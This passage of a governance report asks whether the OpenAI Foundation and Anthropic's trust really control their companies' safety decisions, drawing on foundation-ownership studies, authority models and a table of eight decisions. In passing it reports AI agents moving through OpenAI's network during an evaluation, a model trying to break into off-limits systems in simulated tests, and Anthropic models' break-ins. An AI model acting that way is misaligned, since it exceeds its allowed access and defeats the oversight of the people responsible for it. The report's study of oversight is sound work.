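
### Companies that foundations own

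The Foundation has closer parallels in northern Europe, where charitable foundations control some large companies, including the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) found that listed Danish companies controlled by foundations performed no worse than other listed companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations carried less debt, replaced their managers less often and survived longer.

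These findings are evidence against the idea that a company needs profit-seeking owners to stay competitive. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the studies measured returns, debt and survival, not harm to the public. A foundation that rarely replaces managers may be either patient or passive. Danish foundations also have a public regulator with long experience of supervising them, while California and Delaware have no regulator with that experience.

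In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) measured how separate each Danish foundation's governance was from that of its company, which they called managerial distance. Companies performed better where the distance was greater. This finding is a correlation and concerns profits. But their explanation is that separate boards can judge a company more objectively, and that should apply at least as well to safety. By this measure the OpenAI Foundation is badly designed, because its board overlaps heavily with OpenAI Group's.

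Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation with a minority stake can use its votes forcefully. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls about 77% of the company's votes with about 28% of its capital, a share close to the OpenAI Foundation's original stake. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave after failing to agree with the foundation about the board's future, and the foundation's chair took over. The dispute followed a steep fall in Novo Nordisk's share price as it lost ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs. A foundation that depends on its shares may act quickly when the company is losing money, but that does not show that it would accept losses to prevent harm.

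The Hershey Trust, which funds a school for children in need and controls the American chocolate maker Hershey, illustrates the danger of depending on one company. In 2002 its trustees decided to sell their controlling interest to diversify the trust's investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, arguing that it would hurt the local community, and the trustees gave up. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates from movements in Hershey's share price that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million and all stockholders together about $2.7 billion.

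The Hershey trustees could not sell their controlling interest without giving up control. The OpenAI Foundation apparently can, because its Class N stock is separate from its economic stake. If it gradually sold half its shares and invested the money elsewhere, it would still choose OpenAI Group's directors, but a costly delay would reduce its grant money by half as much as it would have before the sale. It would also have cash to hire its own safety staff.

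By selling, the Foundation would give up part of the gains if OpenAI became much more valuable, and it would find it harder to block a vote to remove directors. A very large sale could also push down the share price. Anthropic could put its trust in a similar position by giving it an endowment that held no Anthropic stock. The trustees could then pay for their own experts without gaining anything from an early launch.

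## What visible decisions reveal about the owners' influence

Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust has publicly vetoed anything its company's managers wanted to do. The owner may be passive, because it learns too little or does not want to intervene. It may watch closely and agree with management. Or managers may be so sure it would intervene that they drop or change risky plans before it sees them. A passive owner gives no protection against management's mistakes, and an owner in the other two cases might, but outsiders see the same lack of vetoes in all three.

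### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. Each can spend effort finding out how good the projects are. A superior who finds out picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate proposed. A superior who does not find out accepts the proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior could have overruled him.

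OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formal authority to halt a release, but if its members cannot judge the test results, management effectively makes the decision.

How often an owner overrules management is a poor measure of the owner's control. The table uses invented numbers for three owners, on the assumption that an owner always overrules management when the owner disagrees and knows enough to judge.

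| Invented owner | Proposals it knows enough to judge | Proposals it would reject if it knew enough | Proposals it overrules | Proposals it would have rejected that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10% | 20% | 2% | 18% |
| Agrees with management | 80% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Managers adjust beforehand | 80% | 2.5%, down from 20% before managers changed their plans | 2% | 0.5% |

Each owner overrules one proposal in 50. With ten proposals a year, each has about an 82% chance of overruling none of them. But the passive owner lets through 36 times as many proposals that it would have rejected. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who counts overrulings must allow for subordinates who censor themselves.

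Their model also suggests when a superior is likely to approve things without really checking them. One cause is overload, which is plausible for a handful of part-time directors overseeing about 200 safety staff. Another is urgency. In one version of the model, a product earns money only until a better one replaces it, so every week of checking leaves less time to sell it. The shorter that time, the sooner the superior stops checking and approves. Companies replace their AI models within months, so a safety committee is under strong pressure to approve quickly.

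A superior who knows little can still influence decisions. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one project would do harm and the subordinate can prove which one it is. The superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules out the harmful project. The OpenAI committee's requests for more data before its final reviews may have worked this way. If so, its members could have had real influence without running any tests themselves.

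The right to overrule can also reduce how much a superior learns. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the superior's may withhold information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule him. He has less reason to withhold it if he makes the final decision himself. By this logic, OpenAI's managers may have more reason than Anthropic's to hide doubts about an AI model from their owner, since only OpenAI's owner has a committee known to have the power to halt a release. But if managers and owner want much the same thing, the owner's authority can encourage them to share information.

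### Anticipated reactions

Political scientists use the term "anticipated reactions" for influence that works because people expect it. When asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, could name only one case in which it had forced the office to change course, a dispute over Venezuela. Yet officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their plans, and because they guessed correctly, they avoided having to change course.

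An occasional visible reversal is useful evidence, because a group that has once forced a change of plan probably also influences plans that never have to change. The OpenAI committee's two formal requests for delay therefore suggest that its influence extends beyond those two cases, especially since its chair testified that its questions had caused other delays.

The same reasoning is less reassuring when applied to Altman's dismissal in 2023. OpenAI's employees and Microsoft forced the board to reverse its decision, and the Foundation's directors may now avoid objecting because they expect to lose to employees and investors. Jesse Fried similarly predicted that Anthropic's trustees would back off if investors strongly opposed them. To act, such an owner would need more confidence that people would comply, rather than better information.

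Managers will adjust their plans only if they believe the owner would act. Aghion and Tirole explain that a patient superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters. Letting smaller disagreements go encourages initiative, but subordinates know she will stop a plan that would do real damage. OpenAI releases models often enough for its committee to build such a reputation. Anthropic's trust acts mainly by electing directors, at most a few times a year, so Anthropic's managers can learn little from its past decisions about how it would respond to a dangerous model.

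### What makes a decision informative

A decision is strong evidence of an owner's influence if it meets five conditions:

- It cost the company significant money or time.
- The owner knew about the issue early enough to affect the outcome.
- Management had wanted to do something else.
- A document or witness records what the owner did.
- Other causes, such as the law, publicity or customers' demands, do not explain the outcome.

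Cost matters because a cheap precaution is easy for any management to accept, whoever owns the company.

An owner cannot influence a decision it never hears about. Axios reports that in June 2026, on-call staff let OpenAI's cyber evaluation continue after responders had traced an alert to agents moving through the company's network. If the committee never heard about the alert, outsiders cannot tell from the episode what it would have done if it had known.

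Management's original intentions are the hardest thing to establish, because companies rarely announce the plans they gave up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a process that could produce evidence of them. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight of these decisions." If the leaders had rejected a safeguard and the committee had then insisted on it, the committee's influence would be hard to deny. OpenAI has not disclosed any such case.

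A record of what the owner did is necessary because an approval can be careful or careless. In its September post about Astra, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release and now considered the safeguards sufficient. The post did not mention the committee, but OpenAI did publish some reassuring results. In one simulation, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The committee could have approved the release after studying these results or without reading them.

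Other causes are hard to rule out for anything that happened after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many of OpenAI's Astra and cyber-related research workloads stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments. A safety committee might well have asked for this, but managers who had just lost control of their agents had good reasons to choose it themselves. Government pressure then increased on October 14, when, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards. Caution at either company after that date is weaker evidence of an owner's influence.

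### A worked example with invented probabilities

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an owner is active, meaning that it studies management's safety decisions and would use its powers if it disagreed.

The first piece of evidence is a year without a public veto. The observer gives this a probability of 0.6 if the owner is active, since an active owner may agree with management or settle disputes privately, and 0.95 if the owner is passive. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 by 0.6/0.95 gives odds of about 0.63 that the owner is active, or a probability of 39%.

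Then the observer learns from sworn testimony that the owner twice asked for a delay. The observer gives this a probability of 0.7 if the owner is active and 0.3 if it is passive, since even a passive owner might make a couple of easy requests. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.63 by 0.7/0.3 gives odds of about 1.47, or a probability of 60%.

So the year of silence lowers the probability that the owner is active, and the testimony then raises it above where it started. But all the inputs are invented, and other reasonable inputs give quite different results.

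| Assumptions | Probability after no public veto | Probability after the delay requests |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 39% | 60% |
| An active owner almost never needs a public veto (0.9 instead of 0.6) | 49% | 69% |
| A passive owner would rarely ask for a delay (0.1 instead of 0.3) | 39% | 82% |
| The delay requests are weak evidence (0.5 if active, 0.4 if passive) | 39% | 44% |
| The observer starts at 25% | 17% | 33% |

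The case of weak evidence may be the most relevant to OpenAI, since both requests may predate the restructuring.

The calculation also treats the two pieces of evidence as independent for a given kind of owner, but they may not be. An active owner that works quietly is less likely to veto something in public and more likely to ask for delays in private. If the probability of such requests among active owners with no public veto is 0.85 instead of 0.7, the final result rises from 60% to 64%.

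Observers must choose the probabilities themselves, but this method shows where two people disagree. One may think that a strong owner would seldom need a public veto, while the other thinks that such an owner would have used one in a year with so many safety incidents.

### Eight decisions compared

The table applies the five conditions to decisions at both companies. Evidence of the owner's influence is "direct" if a document or witness describes what the owner did, and "circumstantial" if the owner was probably involved or an informed observer credits the owner. "Absent" means no public evidence connects the owner to the outcome, though the owner may still have had some influence.

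| Decision | Costly to the company? | Did the owner know in time? | Did management want otherwise? | Other likely causes | Evidence of the owner's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | None | Direct |
| OpenAI's committee asks for two delays | Unknown | Yes | Unclear | Unknown | Direct |
| OpenAI lets its cyber evaluation continue, June 2026 | No | Unknown | No | On-call staff judged it acceptable | Absent |
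| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Yes | Probably, from its briefings | No sign of it | The attack; OpenAI's own framework | Circumstantial |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | Unknown | No | Management's own tests | Absent |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | No | Probably | No | Competition | Absent |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | Yes | Possibly | No sign of it | The model's hacking ability | Circumstantial |
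| Anthropic's trust elects Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 | No | Yes | No sign of it | None | Direct |

The old nonprofit board's dismissal of Altman comes closest to meeting all five conditions, although the directors had incomplete information. The dismissal lasted less than a week. No decision since the restructuring has come as close.

The delay requests are the best evidence that the committee has affected releases. That evidence would be much stronger if outsiders knew what the company lost by delaying and whether managers had argued against it. Narasimhan's election proves that the trust uses its right to choose directors, but not that it has changed a decision about a model.

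Some of the three decisions with no evidence of influence are more worrying than others. If nobody told the committee about the June alert, better reporting might have been enough to fix the problem. But the trustees probably knew in advance that Anthropic would drop its pledge, so a lack of information is less likely to explain their silence.

### How watchdogs and scholars judge these structures

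*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page, gives the harshest verdict. It argues that expecting OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits "was never realistic" and that a year of the company's behavior has proved this. Part of its case concerns directors' business interests. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, from which OpenAI may buy power, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that partners with OpenAI.

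Such ties are a good reason to consider it initially less likely that the Foundation is active, but they are not evidence of what it did about any particular model. The year's safety failures do not prove the campaign's point either, because a committee that was willing to act but knew too little would also have failed to prevent them.

Not For Private Gain (2026) is more careful, and its judgment fits the evidence better. It counts six of the ten people who were Foundation directors in early September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It describes early warning signs that the Foundation is not overseeing the company as the restructuring agreements intended, but it treats the delay requests as encouraging and acknowledges that it lacks much information.

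Law professors Fan and Nguyen call the design of these structures "conflict-laden" and ask whether AI startups that write public purposes into their governance neglect ordinary good practice. They want corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board, which would stop a company from abolishing its committee. But OpenAI's owner and Anthropic's board already have safety committees, and outsiders still cannot tell how much either matters. A law would help more if it also specified what the committee must see, what it may stop and what it must publish.

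In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discuss what would make a company's commitment to safety last when it is "in stark tension with profit." For either owner, this tension would arise if management wanted to release a profitable model and the owner wanted to wait. Until such a case becomes public, the evidence doesn't support confident claims that either structure works or is useless.

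### Disclosures that would help

The most useful disclosures are those that would differ depending on why an owner is silent. The table shows the pattern to expect under each explanation.

| Disclosure | Passive owner | Owner that agrees with management | Owner whose reactions managers anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions, with dates and reasons | Quick approvals with few questions | Approvals after real questions, with few changes | Few refusals, because managers add safeguards before submitting a plan |
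| Dates of notification | Often after management has acted | Before the decision | While the plan is still a draft |
| Dissent | Little or none | Members test the argument but seldom object | Objections to early plans, few to final ones |
| Staffing | Nobody checks management's claims | Staff check the results and usually confirm them | Staff raise problems early, and managers fix them |

Earlier drafts would be especially valuable because they could show influence that a list of final decisions would not. If a release plan gained two weeks of testing between its first draft and its submission, and managers wrote in their messages that they added the testing because they expected the committee to object, that would be strong evidence of anticipated reactions.

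Notification dates would also expose managers who use deadlines to avoid scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without formally modeling it, that a subordinate may submit a plan late if he expects his superior to dislike it. If the committee usually received test results a month before a launch but received one model's results only two days before, outsiders would know which approval to question.

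OpenAI could also publish how often its leaders rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and what the committee did each time. These cases would reveal more than dozens of routine approvals because the company's own experts and its leaders disagreed.

Outsiders need the governing contracts to interpret everything else. If OpenAI Group must get the committee's approval before every major release, each release means the committee said yes. If the committee only has a right to intervene, it may never have reviewed a given release. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the relevant contract language and the board's written consent, which defines the committee's authority. It also asks how directors who sit on both boards have handled conflicts between their duties, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. A board that relied on the company's lawyers would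 find it harder to prepare for a dispute with the company.

For Anthropic, the most informative facts would be when the trustees received the draft that dropped the pledge to pause, and what they said about it. The trust agreement and the other unpublished contracts would clarify what the trustees could have done if they had objected. Anthropic could also publish when it told the trustees about its models' break-ins and about its plan to pause some training.

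Committee members may speak less frankly if they expect their words to be in the news right away, so the companies could release the reasons for a decision some time later. Publication could also tempt a committee to raise a few easy objections for show, so the published record should include what the company lost through each delay and what changed as a result.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could check some of this in confidence. OpenAI's leaders have agreed to meet regularly with officials from both states, but Not For Private Gain notes that nothing about the frequency or content of those meetings is public. The officials could ask for the committee's log and publicly confirm that they had compared it with the company's release dates.
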